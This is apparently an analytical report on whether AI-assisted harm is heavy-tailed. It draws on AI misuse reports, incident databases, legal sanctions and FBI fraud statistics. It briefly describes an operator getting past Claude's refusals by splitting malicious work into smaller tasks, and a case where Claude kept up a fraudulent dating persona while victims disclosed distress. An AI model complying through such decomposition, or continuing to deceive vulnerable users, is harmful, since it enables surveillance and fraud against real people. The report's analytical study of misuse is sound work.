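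In the same six months, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one in nine appeals and less than 0.4% of bans. Neither figure shows how often Anthropic bans users by mistake, because some users banned by mistake will not have appealed, and an operator with many throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes how the Chinese AI company Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send its own customers' requests to Claude. Another Chinese company, Alibaba, had a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Banning a pool like that adds thousands to the count of bans, even though a single operator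 controlled all the accounts.

Conversely, one account can contain several people's requests. One account in the report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had different aims and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A politically motivated hacker worked for a month with stolen access keys, so his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners, in accounts whose use was mostly innocent. A table of harm by account would therefore merge some operators and split others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

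Anthropic's child-safety figures look more like a count of harms, but they have a similar problem. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 concerned images that matched known abuse material, and 2,018 concerned new material that a classifier had detected. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child.

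The abuse shown in the known images took place before anyone uploaded them to Claude, but a report of imminent danger may concern a child who can still be protected. Reports of imminent danger are the smallest category, about 1.3% of the 15,079 reports, yet they could easily matter most. If their number doubled, the total would rise by only about 1.3%.

A company's records also depend on what it looks for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one stage searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A breakdown of OpenAI's cases from that period would have made harm look concentrated in those three categories because investigators weren't looking for other kinds.

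### The riskiest of 832 hackers

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but selected those with enough detail to show which techniques the attackers had used. The sample therefore probably over-represents people who used Claude a lot and leaves out many who tried something once and gave up.

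Two thirds of the 832 accounts (560) used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one part of a network to another after a break-in, which can let an attacker reach the most valuable systems. If the damage depends mainly on getting that far, a small minority of the accounts would be responsible for most of it.

Anthropic gave each attacker a risk score. The share scored at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The company takes this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. That might be right, and the attackers' growing use of Claude inside networks they had already entered also supports it. But the accounts weren't a random sample in either period, so better detection of serious attackers, or fuller records about them, could also have raised the percentage.

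The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques hardly distinguishes them. A state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30, but many medium-risk attackers used about as many. The operation stood out because Claude carried out long sequences of steps with very little human direction. Anthropic gave it the maximum score of 100 under its scoring method.

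Someone reviewing those steps one at a time would have had trouble telling the espionage from ordinary hacking. The score does distinguish them, but because it has a top grade, it can't show how much worse the worst cases are. It also measures how dangerous an attacker is rather than what the victims lost.

### What campaigns look like from inside one request

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report comes closest to a record of campaigns because it groups interactions by operator. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so we can't use them to estimate how common large campaigns are. They show how a campaign's size relates to what happens in each request.

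| Campaign | Use of Claude | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating profiles | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | At least 25,000 people |
| Data theft through a software provider | AI agents did nearly all of the work | About 200 of the provider's customer organisations |
| Surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service | One subscriber used Claude for the engineering | About 25 million SIM cards |
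| Paid political news sites | One account, at least 8,913 articles | Little sign of real readers |
| Russian-backed radio propaganda | One account, daily content | National radio in the Central African Republic |

The dating campaign resembles the hypothetical fraud in the first section, where no single message did much harm. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that claimed all their profiles were human, but about three quarters were Claude playing one of 4,700 characters. Users had to buy coins to keep talking after they used up their message allowance. They exchanged an average of at most 94 messages each with the characters. Anthropic doesn't say how much they spent, but at $20 each, the studio would have taken $500,000, or about 21 cents per message.

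No reviewer could have recognised the fraud from one of these exchanges, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the false claim that the profiles were human appeared in the conversation. Some victims told the character about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. The harm per victim may therefore vary much more than the price of the coins would suggest.

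The attackers in the data theft belonged to a loose group of criminals who steal data and demand money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and from there reached the data of roughly 200 organisations that used its products. Another broke into a different provider and took data from thousands of its customers. Because one break-in at a provider can expose so many of its customers, it can do more damage than a great many ordinary break-ins, and the number of requests is a poor guide to the damage.

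Ranking the two propaganda operations by the number of texts Claude wrote could also easily have put them in the wrong order of reach. The news network published thousands of articles in about 20 languages on some 70 websites, and hundreds of fake accounts promoted them, yet hardly anyone seems to have read them. Like the news network, the radio operation depended on one account, but it had a real station with listeners. On a six-category scale that researchers use for the reach of influence operations, Anthropic put the news network in category two and the radio operation in category four.

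Several operators deliberately kept their individual requests harmless. A Russian buyer evading European trade controls asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which Anthropic describes as "individually mundane". An Iranian operator building tools to spy on people inside Iran made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine of them. The safeguards were less reliable when he split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

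This is a problem for the idea of harm per interaction. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 requests that together lead to the theft of $1 million. We could divide the loss equally, at $1,000 per request, or attribute all of it to the one request that got the operator into the victim's system. The most harmful 0.1% of the requests then account for either 0.1% of the harm or all of it, depending only on how we assign the loss.

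Measuring each request's harm by the difference it made can count the same loss many times. If all 1,000 requests were necessary, leaving out any one would have prevented the $1 million theft, so each would be assigned $1 million of harm and the total would be $1 billion. Only the harm of the whole campaign is clear. When harm depends on many requests together, a tail index per interaction partly depends on how the harm is divided among them, so it is better to estimate the tail per campaign.

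### How unequal are the operators?

For one kind of misuse, Anthropic gives enough numbers to compare operators directly. Five Chinese AI companies secretly collected Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, which Anthropic calls illicit distillation:

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
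| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days |

Alibaba accounts for about 80% of these exchanges. But the periods differ between operators, and its share falls to a little over half when we compare exchanges per day. Alibaba had nearly 400 times as many exchanges as the smallest operator in total, and more than 80 times as many per day.

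Five companies are far too few to estimate a tail index, and it's unclear how much harm to assign to each exchange. Anthropic's main complaints are that rivals get its models' abilities cheaply and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copies. The first is a commercial loss, and the second would hurt people only if somebody later misused a copy. Alibaba might have collected 80% of the answers without causing 80% of the harm, particularly if the last 100 million answers improved its models less than the first 10 million. The table does show that a handful of operators can generate an enormous amount of policy-violating traffic, and a random sample of that traffic would come mostly from one or two of them.

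The report lists notable campaigns and, like news-based incident records, leaves out most of the small ones, so a curve fitted to the sizes of the campaigns it lists would not describe campaigns in general.

Anthropic's report describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the typical case was harmless even in traffic that Anthropic had singled out as suspicious. The five selected case studies don't show this.

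Future campaigns may also differ from these. Anthropic argues that AI agents make attacks cheaper while leaving the potential gains largely unchanged, so targets that were once too small become worth attacking. If that is right, there will be many more small campaigns, and the largest ones could account for a smaller share of the total even as they grow. But Anthropic's own cases include individuals who did what used to take a team, which would make the largest campaigns larger. The report doesn't have the data to show which effect is stronger.

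### What happens after the last message

Most losses happen somewhere the AI company can't see. Anthropic often notices an influence operation while somebody is still building it, but once the material is online, Anthropic relies on outside researchers to find out who read it. The surveillance system in Mali is a more serious example. Anthropic banned the subscriber, but the system runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further development but didn't shut the system down. If security services use it to find and detain an opponent next year, the campaign will have caused that harm long after its last conversation with Claude.

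Even when a case includes a sum of money, that sum may not be a loss. One Russian-speaking criminal in the report stole about 26 gigabytes of data and asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. The victim may have paid nothing but spent heavily on repairs, or the data may have led to thousands of smaller frauds that nobody has connected with the theft.

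User complaints wouldn't fill the gap either. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave higher than average approval to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. A company that relied on complaints would hear from people who regretted sending a text message but miss many of those who had broken with their families over a conspiracy that didn't exist.

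Sharma and colleagues suggest interviewing users and following them over several conversations, which would at least show who is repeatedly at risk and what happened to them. For deliberate misuse, AI companies could take the simpler step of publishing the number of known victims for every campaign they disrupt, including campaigns with few or no victims. A few hundred entries would be enough to test whether the number of victims per campaign is heavy tailed. Data on the size of the losses would still have to come from sources other than the companies.

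## What do incident databases show about the worst cases?

AI companies rarely learn what happened after a conversation ended, but journalists and courts sometimes do. Several organisations keep public databases of reported harm from AI, which include reports of deaths and large losses that a random sample of conversations would probably miss. To estimate these cases' share of the harm, we need to know how a case gets into a database and who decides how bad it was.

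### How a case gets in

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles they happen to have read. Human editors then check the submissions and group articles about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions, 84% of which came from just 123 named people. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic, with language models sorting clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. At the time of that count, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

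The OECD's larger number comes partly from duplicates. The monitor may treat two articles as separate events if they appear more than four days apart, although coverage of a death and the lawsuit that follows can go on for years. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, and three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the topic.

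A single entry can also stand for thousands of harms. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same search, and Mengesha and colleagues estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Plotted by size, the 12 entries would look extremely heavy-tailed, but only because the database lists platform-wide statistics alongside individual cases.

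The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. A language model reads the reports and rates ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool's ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other.

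Only part of this material concerns language models. The most common type of system in the tracker generates deepfake video. When the AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents, 296 involved deepfakes and 75 involved self-driving cars. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from this database and other sources and kept only 68 conversations with language models. It required published text from the conversation and possible harm to the company that ran the chatbot, so the number of incidents involving language models must be higher.

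In almost 90% of the 68 cases, the main harm was to the company's reputation. Financial loss was the main harm in only two, but in one of those Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after its Bard chatbot got a fact wrong in a promotional video. We probably shouldn't take this figure, which would far exceed every other harm in the collection, at face value. Le Jeune and colleagues say only that the error contributed to the fall, and a lower share price is a different sort of loss from stolen savings.

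### A concentration index that rewards rarity

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei tried to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is, using the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents from June 2026. Each incident has three ratings for each of the ten kinds of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm, and one for harm that the model inferred from the description. They found that environmental harm was the most concentrated, followed by harm to infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy.

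Giudici and colleagues used a version of the Gini index, which measures how unequally a total is divided. If ten people own $100 each, the ordinary Gini index is 0, and if one of them owns all the money, it is 0.9. The ordinary index would give some indication of how much of the harm the worst cases account for if it were applied to losses in dollars. But the tracker records only severity ranks, so they applied their version to the number of incidents at each severity level. It is high when most incidents are at the same level, whether that level is mild or severe.

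The paper gives few of the underlying counts. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had a rating of 1 and ten had a rating of 5, leaving 322 at the other levels. The index for a kind of harm would be 0.462 whether every incident had a rating of 1 on all three pathways or every incident had a rating of 5 on all three.

Environmental harm looks like the most concentrated kind of harm, with an index of 0.461. However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

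Giudici and colleagues also calculated a separate score that rises as more incidents move toward the severe end of the scale. Here are both for five of the ten kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Concentration index | Severity score (direct harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| Infrastructure | 0.459 | 0.251 |
| Physical | 0.438 | 0.273 |
| Financial | 0.391 | 0.306 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

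The two rankings of the ten kinds of harm are exact opposites, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't imply greater severity, but they still suggest using it to help set priorities. That seems hard to justify when the harm ranked highest by the index has the fewest serious incidents. The index also can't establish a heavy tail, because ranks don't show how far apart the losses are.

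### What self-driving cars show about counting

A count of incidents doesn't measure risk unless we also know how much people used the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham and colleagues, illustrates this with self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report the miles their cars drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars covered 23.4 million miles and the AI Incident Database added 39 incidents involving them, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall could have been due to chance.

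Mengesha and colleagues estimated chatbot use from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's figures, because chatbots have no equivalent of the mileage report. They estimate that people in the US sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

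Those rates are probably much too high, because they come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it chose for their difficulty. But even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, there would still have been tens of thousands of bad responses in 2025, while the databases contain a handful of individual cases. Most of those responses may have done no lasting harm, and we can't tell from either source how many did.

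Growing use can also raise the largest loss, because more incidents will usually produce a larger one even if the distribution of losses stays the same. With ten times as many incidents, the typical largest loss rises by 2.3 times the average loss if losses are exponential, and becomes 4.6 times as large if they follow a power law with α = 1.5. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that incidents per use seem to be falling while the worst losses are getting bigger, and warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy tailed. Bigger worst losses are weak evidence of that, and to show that the tail had become heavier, we would need to see the largest loss grow faster than the number of incidents can explain.

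California also requires companies to report every collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the news-based record with a much fuller one. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database added at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays. After Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the AI Incident Database recorded more incidents because of press attention.

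The severity ratings also have problems. Of the 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% were in the two lowest levels. They weighted the four levels 1, 3, 10 and 50, which means the three substantial incidents account for 17% of the harm. This doesn't suggest a heavy tail.

But the ratings missed at least two deaths, one in a Tesla in 2016 and one caused by an Uber test car in 2018. Abraham and colleagues suspect that the ratings missed them because they come from a field about national security, not injuries. If both crashes had been rated severe, those two incidents out of 75 would account for 36% of the weighted harm, so an error in fewer than 3% of the cases can hide most of the evidence for a tail.

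Human ratings can also combine realised harm with near misses. An older scale in the AI Incident Database reserves "severe" for cases such as when a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". The database lists six severe incidents, 12 moderate and 19 minor on this scale. To measure realised harm, a reader would have to go back to the reports and separate the deaths from the near misses.

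### Fines for invented court cases

We need to know the size of the harms to describe the shape of the tail. One source is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material that AI made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It also records any monetary penalty. The list grew from 1,455 cases in May 2026 to 2,184 in October.

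The legal data company Vaquill analysed the October version and found 587 US entries involving a lawyer, of which 158 listed a sum of more than $1. These sums include fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The median was $3,000, and 69 of the sums were $5,000 or more. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case that the judge called a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal.

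Vaquill doesn't give the total, but we can work out a minimum. Besides the Oregon case, 68 sanctions were at least $5,000, and another ten must have been at least $3,000 because that was the median. The total is therefore at least $480,000, and the largest sanction accounts for at most 23% of it, which would still be a large share for one case in 158.

The share can differ greatly over a shorter period. ComplexDiscovery counted about $145,000 in sanctions for the first quarter of 2026, and the Oregon case made up roughly three quarters of that. The tally was partial, since the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 federal cases in that quarter.

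As a rough check for a thin tail, we can fit an exponential distribution that puts 69 of 158 sanctions at $5,000 or more. Its mean would be about $6,000, and only about two in a million lists of this length would include a sanction as large as the Oregon one, so a single exponential doesn't describe the sanctions. The tail above $5,000 could still be exponential, though. If sanctions in that range averaged $20,000, an exponential tail would produce one as large as Oregon's in about 6% of lists. Anyone can download Charlotin's list, so it would be easy to run proper tests on the individual sums.

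Those tests would measure sanctions, which are only part of the harm. A sanction also depends on how the lawyer behaves after someone finds the mistake. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that serious consequences were much more common when lawyers misled the court or blamed someone else. Two equally harmful filings could therefore lead to very different monetary sanctions.

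The client may lose far more than the sanctioned lawyer. Smyth (2026), in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, describes an Alabama family whose appeal in a trust dispute was dismissed because their lawyer had cited invented cases. Fines don't measure that loss. Courts also spend time on extra hearings and orders. Vaquill found that 885 of the US entries involved people representing themselves, who can lose a case without paying any penalty. If the lost cases range in value from parking disputes to inheritances, the harm could have a much heavier tail than the sanctions do.

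### How press selection changes the tail

An event can reach a news-based database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI had a part in it, and tells a journalist or another person who will report it. A contributor or software then has to pick up the report. Mengesha and colleagues describe this process as a funnel, and its effect on the tail depends on which cases drop out.

Incident databases often miss minor harms because they aren't newsworthy. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial events. A chatbot mistake that costs someone $40 is unlikely to be reported. The average recorded harm is therefore higher than the true average, and if coverage rises steadily with the size of the loss, a power law looks heavier-tailed than it is, as in the earlier example.

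A sharp cut-off, by contrast, can make harm look more evenly spread, because it removes the small losses and leaves cases that are more alike. Suppose losses are exponential with a mean of $100, and the press reports only those above $500. The worst 1% of all cases account for 5.6% of all harm, but the worst 1% of reported cases account for only 1.8% of reported harm.

Incident databases can miss serious harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot or long-term emotional problems rarely produce an event that anyone could report. If such harm affects millions of people a little, leaving it out makes total harm look more concentrated in a few dramatic cases than it is.

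Large harms can be missing from incident databases because nobody connects them with AI. A company that loses $50 million to hackers may never find out that they used a language model, and the hackers have no reason to disclose it. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't determine whether AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt, partly because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

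Missing even a few cases of this kind could make the tail look much thinner than it is. Suppose 1,000 harms follow a power law with α = 1.1, and we expect the worst ten to account for 66% of the total. If AI's role in those ten is never discovered, the database will contain 99% of the cases but only about a third of the harm. The worst 1% of the remaining cases will then account for about 12% of the recorded harm.

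Even a large and obvious harm may get little coverage, depending on where it happens. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in the US media. AI incident databases have a similar bias. They overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

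The databases therefore probably err in different directions for different kinds of harm. When a chatbot user dies and the family finds the conversations, the case is far more likely to make the news than a thousand cases of mild distress, so the databases probably exaggerate how much of this harm comes from the worst cases. The largest losses from fraud and hacking may be recorded without any mention of AI, so the databases may miss them. Police, banks and insurers record such losses whether or not anyone suspects that a language model was involved, so their records are a better place to look for the tail.

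## Does AI-assisted harm inherit heavy tails from crime, cyberattacks and accidents?

Losses from fraud, hacking and accidents were often heavy tailed before anyone used a language model. When a model helps with a fraud, the loss depends on both how much the model helped and how much money the victim had. AI-assisted harm could therefore inherit a heavy tail from the circumstances in which the model is used, even if the model's help hardly varied from case to case.

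### Multiplying the model's help by the stakes

Suppose R is the amount at stake in an interaction and Z is the fraction of it that somebody loses because of the model. The harm is then R × Z. A theorem by the statistician Leo Breiman describes the tail of such a product. In the version that Ho and Dombry (2017), in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution*, state, R has a power-law tail with index α, Z is independent of R, and the average of Z^α is finite. Then, for large x,

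P(RZ > x) ≈ E[Z^α] × P(R > x),

where P means probability and E[Z^α] is the average of Z^α. The right-hand side is the exceedance curve of the stakes multiplied by a constant, so the harm has the same tail index as the stakes. The condition on Z always holds if nobody can lose more than was at stake, since Z is then never above 1.

For example, suppose the stakes are at least $1,000 and have α = 1.5, so that one task in 1,000 involves more than $100,000 and one in a million involves more than $10 million. Suppose also that the model makes no difference in 90% of tasks, causes half the stakes to be lost in 9%, and causes all of them to be lost in 1%. The average of Z^1.5 is then 0.09 × 0.354 + 0.01, or about 0.042. About one task in 24,000 leads to a loss above $100,000, and one in 24 million to a loss above $10 million.

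Large losses are 24 times rarer than large stakes, but the two curves have the same slope. If a safer model halved the 9% and the 1%, there would be half as many losses of every size and α would still be 1.5.

The roles can also be reversed. If each person's loss is limited, as in the earlier example of fraud campaigns, the number of people a campaign reaches determines how heavy the tail of total harm is.

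### Tail indices in other fields

The data breaches that Maillart and Sornette studied have a tail index of about 0.7. The largest, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities. Maillart and Sornette's explanation for this index fits the inheritance argument well. The sizes of organisations roughly follow a power law with α = 1, and the largest thefts grow with the size of the organisation to the power 1.3. If all thefts grew this way, their tail index would be 1/1.3, or 0.77. They also infer that once a thief is inside an organisation, taking many identities is hardly more work than taking a few.

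Clauset and colleagues' index of 1.38 for deaths in terrorist attacks applies to attacks that killed at least 12 people. They still found power laws when they separated the attacks by type of weapon, though with different exponents. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) studied accidents, where nobody intends the harm, and estimated an index of about 0.7 from 99 nuclear incidents.

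Newer data on cybercrime give similar results. In insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found over 150 events that hit more than one organisation, as well as four catastrophes, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to an α between 0.70 and 0.85. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, estimated a ξ of about 0.81, or an α of about 1.2, from complaints to the French Gendarmerie, most of which concerned fraud. A review, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), reports indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses.

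| What each study measured | Sample | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|
| Identities stolen per breach (Maillart and Sornette) | 956 breaches, fitted above about 70,000 identities | 0.7 |
| Deaths per terrorist attack (Clauset and colleagues) | 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths | 1.38 |
| Damage per nuclear incident (Sornette and colleagues) | 99 incidents, fitted above $50,000 | 0.7 |
| Insured victims per cyber event (Henderson and colleagues) | Over 150 events | 0.70 to 0.85 |
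| Loss per cybercrime complaint (Dacorogna and colleagues) | From a database of over 200,000 records | 1.2 |
| Banks' operational losses (*Infinite-mean models in risk management*) | Eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 |

Several of these indices are below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Six of the eight banking indices were below 1, but only two significantly so. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. The list of nuclear incidents came partly from newspapers, which tend to miss small cases. The French complaints didn't depend on press coverage, and their estimated tail is light enough for a finite mean. They are the closest of these datasets to ordinary fraud, so an α a little above 1 seems a better starting point for AI-assisted fraud than 0.7.

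Published claims about power laws need checking, too. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) attributes about 80% of the losses in its dataset of cryptocurrency exploits to fewer than 50 incidents. It also treats a goodness-of-fit test with p below 0.001 as confirmation of a power law, although a p-value that low would normally be a reason to reject one.

If AI mainly makes attacks more frequent, we might expect α to stay about the same, because the number of harmful events has changed sharply in other fields while the proportion of large ones stayed about the same. Maillart and Sornette found that data breaches became far more common between 2000 and 2006, but the distribution of their sizes barely changed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70%, and Sornette and colleagues again found no significant change in the distribution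 of losses.

### What the FBI's figures show about AI-related fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It is the first of these reports with a section on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). People filed about a million complaints and reported losses of $20.9 billion. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of those losses. Investment scams made up 19% of the AI-related complaints and 71% of the AI-related losses.

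We can use the FBI's totals to check whether criminals mainly use AI for small jobs. These averages include complaints with no financial loss:

| Type of crime | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Investment | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Tech support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | $30,000 | $40,000 |
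| Phishing | $13,000 | $1,100 |
| Extortion | $1,700 | $1,400 |

(In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send money.)

Nothing here suggests that AI-related crimes are smaller than others. But the comparison is rough, because a complaint is counted as AI-related only if somebody suspected AI. A person who lost their savings after a video call with a fake celebrity is more likely to mention AI than one who answered a well-written email. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI was involved, which may be true, but it's also possible that most of those scams didn't use AI.

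How much a victim loses depends partly on how much they have. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Complainants aged 17 or under reported AI-related losses of only $126,000 in total. We would expect this under the inheritance argument, since older people usually have more savings.

We can't fit a tail because the report gives only totals and a few counts, not individual losses. Across all types of crime, 12,444 of the 201,266 complainants aged 60 or over (6%) lost more than $100,000, and together they account for at least 16% of the group's losses. But an exponential distribution with the same average would put 7% of people above $100,000, so we can't infer from this count whether the tail is heavy.

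The report is also a poor record of the largest cyberattacks. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, and none in the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI warns that these figures usually leave out lost business and repairs, and that some victims don't report an amount. Henderson and colleagues, by contrast, count the attack on the payment company Change Healthcare among the events that cost roughly $1 billion or more.

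### When the model's help depends on the stakes

Breiman's theorem requires the model's help to be independent of the stakes, and in practice it often won't be. Cui and Wang (2024), in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector*, prove that the tail index can stay the same under some dependence. For example, if very large stakes are twice as common in interactions where the model helps a lot, and that ratio stays the same as the stakes grow, the constant in front of the exceedance curve changes but α doesn't.

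Stronger dependence between the stakes and the fraction lost does change α. A bank may let a $200 transfer through automatically but phone the customer about a transfer of $200,000. If the fraction lost is inversely proportional to the square root of the stakes, the loss grows only with their square root. An α of 1.5 for the stakes then becomes an α of 3 for the losses, and the worst 1% of losses account for 4.6% of the total instead of 21.5%. If attackers put more effort into richer targets, α falls and the tail gets heavier.

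Criminals might also use AI more often for small jobs. A gang that sends a million messages has an obvious use for a language model, while a gang planning one enormous theft may prefer to rely on experienced people. If the chance of using AI is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, the α of AI-assisted losses is 0.5 higher than that of all losses. If the α of all losses is 1.23, as in the French complaints, the worst 1% would account for 14% of AI-assisted losses, against 42% of all losses. The FBI's averages give little support to this idea, but they can't rule it out.

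A criminal who used AI might have caused the same loss without it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts to steal $1,000 and ten attempts to steal $1 million. AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3% for the small thefts, but only from 30% to 31% for the large ones, because the people who attempt large thefts are already good at it. The expected losses with AI are $300,000 from small thefts and $3.1 million from large ones, so large thefts account for 91% of the total. But AI added $200,000 to the expected losses from small thefts and $100,000 to those from large ones, so large thefts account for only a third of the added harm.

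The inheritance argument has a serious weakness. The loss data show how much people lose in frauds and attacks, but the question is how much more they lose because of a model. The two could have quite different tails. None of the datasets above measures the additional loss, and neither do the FBI's AI figures, which count the whole loss whenever AI was mentioned.

### Harm that grows with the number of victims

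Some of the harm from language models may not be heavy-tailed. A bad answer about a rash can hurt the person who reads it, and perhaps their family, but usually nobody else. If every victim suffers between one and ten units of harm, the worst 1% of victims account for at most about 9% of the total, so the total depends mainly on how many victims there are.

Petty fraud is the clearest example. Nine in ten Americans have encountered a cyber scam, according to Consumer Reports research covered in CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*. If 50 million people each lost $20 to model-written scams, the total would be $1 billion, more than all the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. Few people would report losing $20. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion, while estimates of annual losses exceed $500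 billion, so complaints may cover only a small part of the total.

Not all fraud is bounded in this way. One man in the Fortune article lost $800,000 of his retirement savings. A victim's wealth limits how much a fraudster can take, and wealth is distributed very unequally. The argument from volume is stronger for scams that ask everyone for about the same small sum than for investment scams, which take whatever the victim has.

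The harm from a conversation about suicide has a firmer limit, because a suicide usually kills only one person. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If bad answers raised their risk of death by one in 100,000, about 12 more people would die. The smallest attacks in Clauset and colleagues' tail killed as many, but these 12 deaths would happen in different places and people might not connect them. Detecting such an effect would take large studies of users, and the worst conversation on record would be of very little use in estimating its size.

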